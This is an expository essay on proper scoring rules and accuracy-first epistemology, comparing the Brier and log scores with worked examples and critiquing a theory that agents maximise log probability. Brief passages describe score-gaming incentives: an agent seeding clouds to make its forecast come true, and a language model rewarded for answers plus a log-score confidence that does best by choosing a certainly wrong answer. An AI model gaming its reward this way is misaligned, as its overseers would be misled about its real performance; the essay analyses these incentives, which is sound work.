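# Epistemic utility and proper scoring rules as a theory of what intelligent agents optimise

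## The claim that agents maximise accuracy

A scoring rule is a function that scores a probability forecast against the actual outcome. Meteorologists and statisticians use scoring rules to check forecasts and to encourage experts to report honestly. Some philosophers use the score to measure how good a state of belief is, and call it epistemic utility. A few theorists of agency describe agents as maximising such a score whenever they act. Because they all use much the same formulas, it is easy to carry a conclusion from one use to another without checking that it still holds.

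A forecaster announces that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If she means it, 0.7 is her credence in rain, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The next day she receives a Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the announced probability and the truth value, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. She can calculate her expected penalty in advance by weighting each penalty by her credence in the corresponding outcome and adding the results: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she announced 90% or 50% while believing 70%, her expected penalty would be 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by reporting her actual credence.

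In the morning she has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and now she cares about more than being right. Suppose she values a dry walk with empty hands at 10, carrying an umbrella under a clear sky at 8, carrying it through rain at 7, and getting soaked at 0. These numbers are her practical utilities, which measure how much she values the outcomes of her acts. With a 0.7 probability of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she takes it.

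With those preferences she would take the umbrella at any credence above about 22%. A rival who gives rain only a 30% chance therefore takes one too. If it rains, both arrive equally dry, but the rival's penalty is 0.49 and hers is 0.09. A colleague who shares her credence but enjoys walking in the rain leaves the umbrella at home and gets the same penalty as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) starts from the same choice about an umbrella. It keeps the possible states of the world but replaces the possible actions with possible states of belief, and the ordinary utility function with one that gives the purely epistemic value of each state of belief in each state of the world. If the Brier score is the measure, epistemic utility is the penalty with its sign reversed.

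### Three claims about accuracy

The most modest claim is that accuracy is the right measure of how good beliefs are. Statisticians who elicit and evaluate forecasts need to assume roughly this much. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes scoring rules as a way to assess the quality of probabilistic forecasts, and says that proper ones encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the rules grew in the 1970s into a principled method with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology, and into a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

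None of this work supposes that the forecaster values accuracy for its own sake. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) retells a game by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage in which the player is a miser who wants only money. She receives a dollar for naming a number for each proposition on a list. Once the truth is known, she must pay back part of the dollar, and a quadratic rule such as the Brier score determines how much. If she maximises her expected payoff, she will name her real degree of belief in each proposition. Whoever set up the game cares about accuracy, but the score matters to the miser only as ordinary practical utility.

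Joyce thinks that arguments of this kind give the wrong sort of reason for having orderly credences. They show that disorderly credences are imprudent, but he wants to know what is wrong with them as representations of the world. He argues that a full belief is either true or false, while a partial belief can be closer to the truth or further from it, so it is better to be more confident in a truth and less confident in a falsehood. From this he draws the Norm of Gradational Accuracy. An epistemically rational agent must judge her partial beliefs by how close they come to the truth, and must strive for a system of them that, in her best judgment, is likely to be at least as accurate overall as any other she might adopt. The norm is meant to hold regardless of whether following it is prudent.

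Joyce calls accuracy "the basic epistemic goal". The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes it the only one. In the abstract of a talk, UC Irvine's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2015), he begins from the claim that closeness to the truth is the "sole fundamental virtue" of degrees of belief, and he says that four norms follow:

- credences should obey the axioms of probability;
- on learning something, an agent should move to the credences she already had conditional on it;
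- if she learns the objective chances, her credences should match them;
- with no evidence at all, she should spread her credence equally over the possibilities.

In Pettigrew's accuracy-first epistemology, evidence matters only because of its connection to accuracy. This is a much stronger claim than that a particular measure of accuracy is the right one. Someone could agree that the Brier score grades forecasts correctly and still think that a belief supported by good evidence is better than an equally accurate lucky guess.

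The arguments for the view share a form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. One premise puts conditions on what can count as epistemic utility, another takes a rule from ordinary decision theory, and a theorem connects the two to a norm of belief. A simple example uses outright belief instead of credences. Suppose a true belief is worth R and a false one −W, with W greater than R, so that error is worse than truth is good. Take two propositions that cannot both be true. Believing both scores R − W if one is true and −2W if neither is, both below zero, while suspending judgment on both scores zero. Under the decision rule, it is irrational to choose an option that does worse than another in every possible state, so believing both is irrational, and this follows without any premise about money, action or what the beliefs are for.

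Leitgeb and Pettigrew, in a two-part paper of 2010, derive the core tenets of Bayesianism from a single norm, that an agent ought to minimise the inaccuracy of her partial beliefs, though the characteristic claim of the "objective" Bayesians needs an extra assumption. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Pettigrew's later book, *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, observes that results like these can serve as arguments for the norms or, for a reader who already accepts the norms, as a defence of the idea that no value besides truth is needed to explain them. The reviewer also says that Pettigrew is open about having chosen his target norms in advance. The reviewer thinks the weakest premises are the rules of rational choice, rather than the assumptions about how to measure accuracy. To get the norm of equal credences, for instance, Pettigrew considers an agent who cares only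 about the worst case, and it is unclear why anyone should ignore all the cases between the worst and the best. Accuracy-first epistemology may well be right, but it needs assumptions that the statisticians' use of scoring rules does not.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) makes the boldest claim, which is about action. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treats what the agent does as a sample from that distribution. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that its distribution gives to that outcome. This is the log score, which the paper calls the agent's epistemic utility. On this account, an agent with a preference for cats is a distribution that gives high probability to the sight of petting a cat, and a hungry agent gives high probability to outcomes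 in which it gets food.

Lee and colleagues argue mainly from engineering. Developers train language models and most other modern neural networks to maximise the expected log probability of the training data, so Lee and colleagues take log probability as the utility that such a network implicitly has. They model the link with action on active inference, a theory on which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between a model's predictions and observations. They mention in passing, as a point of agreement, that the same logarithm is used to grade forecasts.

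The theory starts by giving each agent two separate functions, a probability distribution for its beliefs and a welfare function for its preferences. The first existence proof relies on the two being different, since every agent in it is nearly certain of one outcome and most values another. Lee and colleagues set welfare equal to log probability only later, and this is an assumption about agents that does not follow from the mathematics. They say that maximising the log score gives an agent an incentive to learn how outcomes are actually distributed, but the hungry agent expects food because it is hungry. If the cupboard is empty, an accurate agent gives food a low probability and a hungry one gives it a high probability, so a single distribution cannot represent both accurate beliefs and hunger.

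### Beliefs and goals as separate inputs

The difficulty does not arise on the standard picture from economics and game theory, which Lionel Levine (2026) compares with active inference in *Math for AI safety*. On the standard picture, a utility maximiser has a model of how the world works, beliefs that it updates by Bayes's rule, and a utility function over whole courses of events. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Beliefs and goals are separate inputs, and either can go wrong alone. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and a drone with a friendly goal but a faulty map will set the pizza down in traffic. The forecaster's umbrella decision fits this scheme, with 0.7 as her belief and 10, 8, 7 and 0 as her utilities.

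The usual defence of the view that agents maximise expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, and satisfies two further axioms about how preferences respond to changes and mixtures of probabilities, then it behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem doesn't specify what the agent values, and it gives accuracy no special place among goals. As Levine notes, a standard utility maximiser values information only because it helps the agent choose better.

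Richard Ngo, one of the three researchers behind the log-score account, objects to the separation of beliefs from goals, first because the two share concepts. Suppose the forecaster comes to think that "rain" lumps together drizzle, which hardly wets anyone, and downpours, which do. She has to rework both her credence in rain and her dislike of it, since both used the old concept. She can use Bayes's rule to revise credences on evidence, but the standard picture has no matching rule for revising a utility function when one of its concepts is split. Ngo also objects that agents learn heuristics before they understand them. A man who takes an umbrella whenever his neighbour does may stay dry for years without any opinion about the weather. A theorist can assign him a credence and a utility that would produce the habit, but it is doubtful that either actually played a part in it.

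These are reasonable complaints, and Levine adds a related one, that exact Bayesian updating and a search through every course of events require far more computation than any real agent has. The complaints count against the standard picture as a description of limited agents that are still learning, but they do much less to support the log score. Credence and utility can share a vocabulary and still be different quantities. The forecaster who has split "rain" into drizzle and downpours still has to say how likely each is and how much she minds it. And a probability distribution over outcomes is no better a guide to what goes on in the head of the man with the neighbour than a credence and a utility are.

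Redescribing an agent in terms of log probability also settles little. Levine shows that any bounded utility over observations equals the logarithm of some "goal distribution" plus a constant, so the redescription is always possible and tells us nothing about a particular agent. Levine's version of active inference also keeps two distributions, one for what the agent expects and another for what it would like to observe. Lee and colleagues use one distribution for both, which is a stronger commitment than the theory they take as their model requires. Levine reports that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal, so watching what an agent does will not easily settle the question.

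Does the support for accuracy as a measure of belief, then, carry over to the claim that agents act so as to maximise an accuracy score? There is a reason to doubt that it carries over automatically, and it lies in the score itself. If outcomes follow a distribution Q and the forecaster reports q, her expected log score is

Σ Q(o) log q(o),

with the sum running over the outcomes o. Statisticians and accuracy-first epistemologists hold Q fixed, since the weather does not depend on the forecast, and ask which q is best. An agent that acts can change Q. The forecaster who has said 70% scores log 0.7, about −0.36, if it rains and log 0.3, about −1.20, if it stays dry, so if she cared only about her score and had the means to seed the clouds, she would seed them. Her forecast would look better for it, but that is no reason to think that she wanted rain, or that she ought to have made it.

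## How strictly proper scoring rules work, and what sets the log score apart

If we leave cloud-seeding aside, the forecaster can raise her expected score only by changing her report. Write S(q, o) for the score that a report q earns when the outcome o occurs. A person whose real probabilities are p expects to score

Σ p(o) S(q, o)

if she reports q. The rule is proper if, whatever p happens to be, no report has a higher expected score than p itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A rule that paid everyone a flat fee would be proper, since honesty would cost nothing, but it would not be strictly proper, since lying would cost nothing either.

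The forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain. The table shows her expected score for four possible reports under the log score, the Brier score and a penalty equal to the absolute difference between her report and the truth value.

| Report | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
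| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain minimises her expected penalty under the log and Brier scores by reporting 0.7. Under the absolute-distance penalty, if she reports a probability of q, her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she does best by reporting that rain is certain. Anyone with a credence above one half has the same incentive to exaggerate.

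Absolute distance looks like a natural measure of error, and it does have one property that a measure of accuracy needs. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) calls a measure truth-directed if moving a credence closer to the truth value always improves its score. Every strictly proper measure is truth-directed. Absolute distance is truth-directed too, but it isn't proper, so "closer is better" is a weaker requirement than strict propriety. (Whether a concern for accuracy alone justifies the stronger requirement is a separate question.)

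With several propositions, absolute distance can even favour denying all of them when one must be true. Pettigrew gives an example in *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. A credence of 1/3 in each incurs a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever is true, while a credence of 0 in each incurs a penalty of only 1.

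Meteorologists have encountered the problem in practice. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, encourages her to overstate the probabilities of the outcomes she thinks most likely. They also warn that skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast such as the historical frequency, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

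A little calculus shows why the log score works. With credence p in rain and a report q, the expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Raising q increases the first term at the rate p/q and decreases the second at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − q). At the best report these rates are equal, which happens only when q = p. The second derivative, −p/q² − (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is negative everywhere, so q = p is the maximum. With more than two outcomes, the forecaster divides a total probability of 1 among them. At the best division, she gains nothing by moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another, so the ratio p(o)/q(o) must be the same for every outcome. Since p and q both sum to 1, that ratio must be 1.

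For the Brier penalty, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the report q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at the honest report, q = p. For absolute distance, the derivative is 1 − 2p, which doesn't depend on q, so the forecaster can always minimise her expected penalty by reporting 0 or 1.

In all these calculations p is a constant. If the announcement made rain more or less likely, p would vary with q, the derivative would gain another term, and the honest report would not in general be the best one. Strict propriety therefore guarantees that an honest report is best only when the report does not affect the outcome it forecasts.

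### The convex function behind each rule

The general recipe for strictly proper rules is easiest to see on a graph. Under the Brier rule, a report of 0.7 for rain scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry. Someone with credence p in rain therefore expects a score of −0.09p − 0.49(1 − p) from that report. Each report's expected score, plotted against p, is a straight line, and the line for 0.7 rises from −0.49 at p = 0 to −0.09 at p = 1.

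Let G(p) be the expected score of a person who has credence p and reports it honestly. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve with a height of 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The line for the report 0.7 touches this curve at p = 0.7 and runs below it everywhere else, because people with other credences get a higher expected score by reporting their own. A curve that lies above all its tangents, except where they touch it, is strictly convex.

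The recipe runs in the other direction as well. Take any smooth, strictly convex function G, draw its tangent at q, and read the two scores from the ends of the tangent:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the proposition is true,

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q) if it is false.

At 0.7 the Brier curve has a height of −0.21 and a slope of 0.4. The tangent there reaches −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 at the right end and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 at the left end. These are the scores we started with.

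John McCarthy gave a characterisation of this kind for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made the finite version rigorous and extended it to outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities. Their theorem assumes that scores are finite, except that a report may score minus infinity when it gives zero probability to something that happens.

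Since there are infinitely many strictly convex functions, there are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose that it rains on 10% of days, and that one forecaster always announces 1% while another always announces 25%. Relative to always announcing 10%, the first forecaster's average extra loss under the Brier score is 0.0081 a day and the second's is 0.0225, so the first does better. Under the log score, their extra losses are about 0.144 and 0.072, so the second does better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* points out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record.

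The disagreement comes from the curvature of G. When a report misses the correct probability by a small amount δ, the expected loss is about half of G″ times δ². *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares the common rules this way. For the Brier score, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so an error of one percentage point adds the same expected loss at any probability. For the log score, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 0.01. The spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the whole vector of probabilities, penalises errors most in the middle of the range. Mistaking a 10% chance for a 1% chance therefore adds much more expected loss under the log score than under the Brier score. The curvature can also be interpreted as a weighting of practical decisions.

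### Entropy and relative entropy

For the log score, the expected score of an honest report is G(p) = Σ p(o) log p(o). Reversing the sign gives the entropy of p, H(p), which is the penalty a person expects given her own probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain she is. With two outcomes, it ranges from 0, when she is certain, to log 2, about 0.693, when her credence is one half. The forecaster's entropy is 0.611.

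If she reports q instead of p, her expected score falls by

Σ p(o) log p(o) − Σ p(o) log q(o) = Σ p(o) log (p(o)/q(o)).

This is the relative entropy of p from q, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D(p‖q). When she believes 0.7 and announces 0.9, it is −0.611 − (−0.765), or about 0.154. Rearranging gives

expected log score = −H(p) − D(p‖q).

The forecaster's report does not affect the first term. The second term is zero if her report is honest and negative otherwise, so the log score is strictly proper.

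The same equation holds if we replace p with Q, the actual distribution of outcomes. It then divides a forecaster's average score into the unpredictability of the weather and the error in her forecasts. A mediocre forecaster in a desert may well outscore an excellent one on a coast with changeable weather, so Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing the scores of forecasters who did not forecast the same events.

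Every strictly proper rule has its own versions of these quantities. For the Brier score, the loss from reporting q instead of p is the squared distance between them. Unlike relative entropy, squared distance is symmetric. An agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses 0.04 under the Brier score, and so does one that believes 0.9 and reports 0.7. Under the log score, the first agent loses 0.154 and the second loses 0.116.

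### Locality, additivity and code length

The best-known argument for the log score is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose that tomorrow may be dry, drizzly or very wet, and that it turns out dry. One forecaster gave 0.5 to dry and 0.5 to drizzle, while another gave 0.5 to dry and 0.25 to each of the others. Both get a log score of −0.693. Their Brier penalties, summed over the three possibilities, are 0.5 and 0.375, because the second forecaster split the remaining 0.5 between two outcomes instead of putting it all on one.

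With three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that is local. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proved this in 1979 for smooth rules, and *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) states the result for finite sets of outcomes. The proof for smooth rules is short. A local rule that treats all outcomes alike gives the score g(q(o)) for some function g. At the best report, the forecaster gains nothing by moving a little probability between outcomes, so p(o)g′(q(o)) must be the same for every outcome. If the honest report is always the best one, then x g′(x) = y g′(y) for any two probabilities x and y that can appear together in one distribution.

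With three outcomes, any two positive probabilities can appear together if their sum is less than 1. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.7 cannot appear together, but each can appear with 0.1, so x g′(x) must have the same value for both. Therefore x g′(x) equals a constant, a, for all probabilities between 0 and 1, which gives g(x) = a log x + b. With two outcomes, x can appear only with 1 − x, so the argument fails. The Brier score also passes the test in that case, because one probability determines the other. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) includes the same restriction to more than two outcomes.

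Bernardo thought that when we assess a scientist's conclusions, we should count only the probability she gave to the truth or its immediate neighbourhood. Gneiting and Raftery consider the desirability of locality open to debate and note that atmospheric scientists have often wanted the opposite. If the day turns out dry, a forecaster who gave 0.5 to dry and 0.5 to drizzle was surely closer than one who gave 0.5 to dry and 0.5 to a downpour. The log and Brier scores treat the two forecasts as equal. The ranked probability score compares the forecast and the outcome cumulatively, category by category, and gives them penalties of 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) uses this score as a model for strictly proper rules that take account of other relationships between categories.

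On the other side, Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that rules without locality can favour the wrong forecast. In his main example, the continuous version of the ranked probability score can favour a forecast with two peaks over its rival when the outcome falls between the peaks, even though the two-peaked forecast gave that outcome no probability and the rival gave it a good deal. The Brier score can also favour a forecaster who gave the outcome less probability, though on a smaller scale. If it stays dry, someone who gave 0.45 to dry and 0.275 to each of the others has a penalty of about 0.454, while the forecaster who gave 0.5 to dry and 0.5 to drizzle has a penalty of 0.5. I doubt there is a general answer to whether a rule should be local. A near miss is worth something to a town planner preparing for floods, but in an election it may not matter which losing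 candidate got the rest of the probability.

I think the argument from additivity is stronger. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first event, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 0.7 chance on each of two days, independently, and both are dry. If we score the days separately, her log score is −1.204 each day. If we treat the two days as a single event with four possible outcomes, she gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.09, and log 0.09 is −2.408, the same total. Her Brier penalty, summed over all the outcomes in each case, is 1.96 when we score the days separately and about 1.16 when we score them together. So the Brier score depends on how we divide the record into forecasts.

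Because log scores add across forecasts, the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which statisticians use to weigh evidence. The ratio compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the whole record. Choosing the model with the highest total log score is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard method of fitting a statistical model.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) goes further and argues that no other strictly proper rule produces evidence that multiplies correctly over a sequence. To test whether a coin is fair, for example, we can compare that hypothesis with a rival that gives heads a probability of 3/4. After each toss, we multiply a running total by the exponential of the rival's advantage in score. Under the log score, the factor is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which averages exactly 1 if the coin is fair, so a large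 total is good evidence against fairness. Under the Brier score, the average factor for a fair coin is about 0.995, so the expected total shrinks towards zero as the test goes on.

The log score can also be read as the length of a message. With logarithms to base 2, the ideal code for someone with probabilities q uses −log₂ q(o) bits for the outcome o. If four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly these lengths. The average length is then 1.75 bits, which is the entropy. If the outcomes are actually equally likely, the average is 2.25 bits. A code designed for equal probabilities would need only 2, and the extra quarter of a bit is the relative entropy. When the probabilities aren't powers of one half, codeword lengths only approximate the ideal for single outcomes, but the average length per outcome gets as close to it as we like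 when we encode long sequences together.

Du emphasises this interpretation. A one-bit lead in log score means one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. Du finds no comparably direct meaning in the other scores he considers.

### The cost of a confident error

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts a probability of zero on something that happens. No number of good forecasts can then repair her average. One argument for this severity is that, under Bayes's rule, no amount of evidence would have raised her probability above zero. But people round small probabilities to zero, and computer models produce zeros through approximation, so a minor error can ruin an otherwise good record. Among online forecasting tournaments, Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

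Putting a floor under the score would fix this, but the score would no longer be proper. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows this for a version that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.0005. If it happens, she gets log 0.001 whether she reported 0.0005 or zero. If it doesn't, she scores slightly better for having reported zero. She therefore does better in expectation by reporting zero, so the floor removes her incentive to distinguish very unlikely events from impossible ones.

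The severity causes a different problem when accuracy is only part of what someone is paid for. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines a way of training language models in which a model gives an answer together with a confidence in it. The model earns 1 for a correct answer, plus a proper score for the confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the confidence is honest, then with the Brier score the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so better answers always earn more. With the log score it is

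p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong, about −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right, and negative until p reaches about 0.65. A model that could give only the first two answers would do best to choose the certainly wrong one and report a confidence of zero. The problem arises because the model also chooses which answer to be scored on. Once the answer is fixed, the log score is still strictly proper for the confidence.

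The log score can also be too generous when the quantity is continuous. A forecaster of a real number gives a density, which can be as high as she likes over a narrow enough interval. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the possible answers formed a discrete set, so competitors could improve their log scores by putting artificial spikes of density on those values. Organisers can avoid this problem by restricting forecasts to the values that can occur.

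### The dispute over the Brier score

Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue directly for the Brier score. Their most powerful condition is that a measure of inaccuracy must depend only on the Euclidean distance between a person's credences and the truth values, and must increase with that distance. Together with their other conditions, this leaves only the Brier score. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they give no reason for choosing Euclidean distance. If we add up the absolute differences instead and keep the other conditions, we get the absolute-distance penalty, under which denying all three propositions was better than giving each a credence of a third. That is a good reason to reject the absolute-distance penalty, but it does not single out the Brier score from the many other strictly proper rules.

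Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia reach the Brier score in another way. They assume that inaccuracy depends on the difference between a credence and the truth value, and they add a condition about how it responds to the order in which a person ranks propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why inaccuracy should depend on differences rather than ratios. Replacing differences with ratios in their conditions allows the sum of the log penalties for the true propositions as a measure of inaccuracy. The choice between differences and ratios seems to me close to the center of the disagreement. Credences of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but the second is ten times smaller, and if the proposition is true, the log penalty for the second is larger by 2.3.

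Savage's work suggests a better argument for the Brier score. He showed that, with two outcomes, if a proper rule's expected loss is the same for mistaking p for q as for mistaking q for p, that loss must be proportional to (p − q)². This gives people who want a symmetric measure of distance between credences a reason to prefer the Brier score, but not people who think overconfidence is worse than underconfidence.

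Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object that the Brier score can get worse when a person's evidence plainly improves. Suppose a detective gives a credence of 0.1 to the guilt of Adams, 0.3 to Baker and 0.6 to Clark, and that Adams did it. Baker then produces a perfect alibi, so the detective rules him out and keeps the ratio between her other two credences, which become 1/7 for Adams and 6/7 for Clark. She has eliminated a falsehood and become more confident in the truth, yet her Brier penalty rises from 1.26 to about 1.47. Her log score improves from −2.30 to −1.95.

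The objection matters because philosophers have relied so heavily on the Brier score. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) lists arguments that use it to support two of Pettigrew's four norms: the axioms of probability and conditionalisation (the rule for updating on new information).

Philosophers have a reason not to simply switch to the log score. The version that handles the detective correctly scores only her credence in the true hypothesis, and it works only because we have already assumed that her credences are probabilities. Without that assumption, she could give every proposition a credence of 1 and never be penalised. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a rule of this form cannot support the argument that credences which break the probability axioms are less accurate, in every possible case, than some credences that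 obey them.

We can recover the argument by also scoring the false propositions, adding log(1 − c) for each falsehood with credence c. But this version is no longer local, and it faces the same objection as the Brier score, because the detective's total falls from about −3.58 to −3.89 when she rules out Baker. This helps explain why Fallis and Lewis conclude more broadly that accuracy-first philosophers cannot justify both the axioms and conditionalisation. Park replies in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* that they reach their conclusions somewhat too quickly.

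*Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies more specifically that Fallis and Lewis ignore how close the false hypotheses are to the truth. If the temperature is 10 degrees and someone rules out 11 degrees, she may move much of her credence to 20 degrees, and then she is not obviously better off. The paper recommends weighted rules that account for this closeness. The reply is convincing for temperatures, but less so for the detective, since Clark is no closer to being Adams than Baker was. A defender of the Brier score could still say that she has become 86% confident that an innocent man is guilty, and that this matters. Intuitions about the case seem to me too weak to decide between the rules.

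Under any strictly proper rule, a person who updates correctly never expects free information to make her less accurate. One reason is that she might be wrong and the information might correct her. In *More on strong open-mindedness* (2026), Alexander Pruss sets this reason aside by supposing that she is already right. He calls a rule strongly open-minded if it still permits her to accept the information. By his account, the log score is strongly open-minded, but the Brier and spherical scores are not.

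Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.9 in a diagnosis, and a free test will move her credence to either 0.8 or 1, which she considers equally likely. The test lowers her expected Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.08, so she should welcome it. But if the diagnosis is correct, the test has a 5/9 chance of moving her to 1 and a 4/9 chance of moving her to 0.8. Her expected Brier penalty then rises from 0.01 without the test to 4/9 × 0.04, or about 0.018, with it. Her expected log score improves even in this case, from −0.105 to −0.099.

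The calculation generalises. Let T(x) and F(x) be the scores of a credence x in a proposition when it is true and when it is false. If we suppose the proposition is true, the chance of each result is multiplied by the credence that result would produce and divided by the present credence. The test is therefore worth taking in every such case exactly when xT(x) is convex. If we suppose the proposition is false, the condition is that (1 − x)F(x) is convex. Pruss prints F(1 − x) in the second condition, which appears to be a slip, since the log score would then fail it. For the log score, the two functions are x log x and (1 − x) log(1 − x), which are both convex. For the Brier score, the first function is −x(1 − x)², which is not convex above a credence of 2/3.

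The doctor still has no reason to refuse the test, since she doesn't know that the diagnosis is correct. But a colleague who does know, and who cares about her Brier score, has a reason to keep the test from her, because an unlucky result could mislead her even though she would interpret it perfectly well. Pruss calls this pure-risk-based paternalism. He warns that he hasn't written down some of his proofs and that they may be wrong, though the convexity test is easy to check for the log and Brier scores. If another of his results holds, any sufficiently smooth rule that is strongly open-minded must be unbounded. Such a rule would never give the colleague this reason to withhold the test, but the penalty for confident errors would have no limit.

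## What maximising accuracy requires of beliefs and inquiry

Accuracy-first philosophers use strictly proper scoring rules to argue that anyone who cares about accuracy should have credences that obey the laws of probability, should plan to learn by Bayes's rule, and should welcome evidence they can get without giving anything up.

### Credences that break the laws of probability

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Her credences are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability, which require the two to sum to 1. If it rains, her total Brier penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and the total is the same if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each has a penalty of 0.50 either way. The coherent credences are therefore more accurate whether or not it rains, which decision theorists describe by saying that they dominate the incoherent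 ones.

A graph shows why, with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other. The two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. A person's Brier penalty is the squared distance from her credences to the true corner. If her credences are (0.6, 0.6), the perpendicular from that point meets the line at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either corner is her squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner. Her penalty is therefore 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 higher than it would be at (0.5, 0.5), whether or not it rains.

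For other strictly proper rules, we replace the foot of the perpendicular with the coherent point nearest by the rule's own measure of loss. If we apply the log score to both propositions, the credences of 0.6 score −1.427 and the credences of 0.5 score −1.386, whatever happens.

No other credences can be at least as accurate as coherent ones in every possible case. If some were, a person with the coherent credences would have to expect them to be at least as accurate as her own. But under a strictly proper scoring rule, she expects any other credences to be less accurate than hers.

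Joyce first derived a dominance result in 1998 from six conditions on measures of inaccuracy. Maher objected in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. By 2009 Joyce had conceded that the conditions were "not all well justified", as John Norton recounts in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, and had turned to weaker ones. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved the result for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule that sums the scores for individual propositions. Pruss (2021) reports in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that the theorem holds even if the rule doesn't sum scores this way, though the first published proof of this had flaws.

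Continuity matters more, as Pruss shows with a strictly proper rule for two outcomes whose scores jump at even odds. A person with a probability of one half for each outcome scores about 1.71 if the first happens and 0.71 if the second does. If she leans very slightly towards the second outcome, the two scores swap. Because of this jump, the rule could give some incoherent credence a score of 1.2 in both cases, and no coherent credence would dominate it, since none scores above 1.2 in both. Yet every coherent person expects more than 1.2 from her own credences, so the rule is still strictly proper. Pruss shows that a condition somewhat weaker than continuity rules out such cases.

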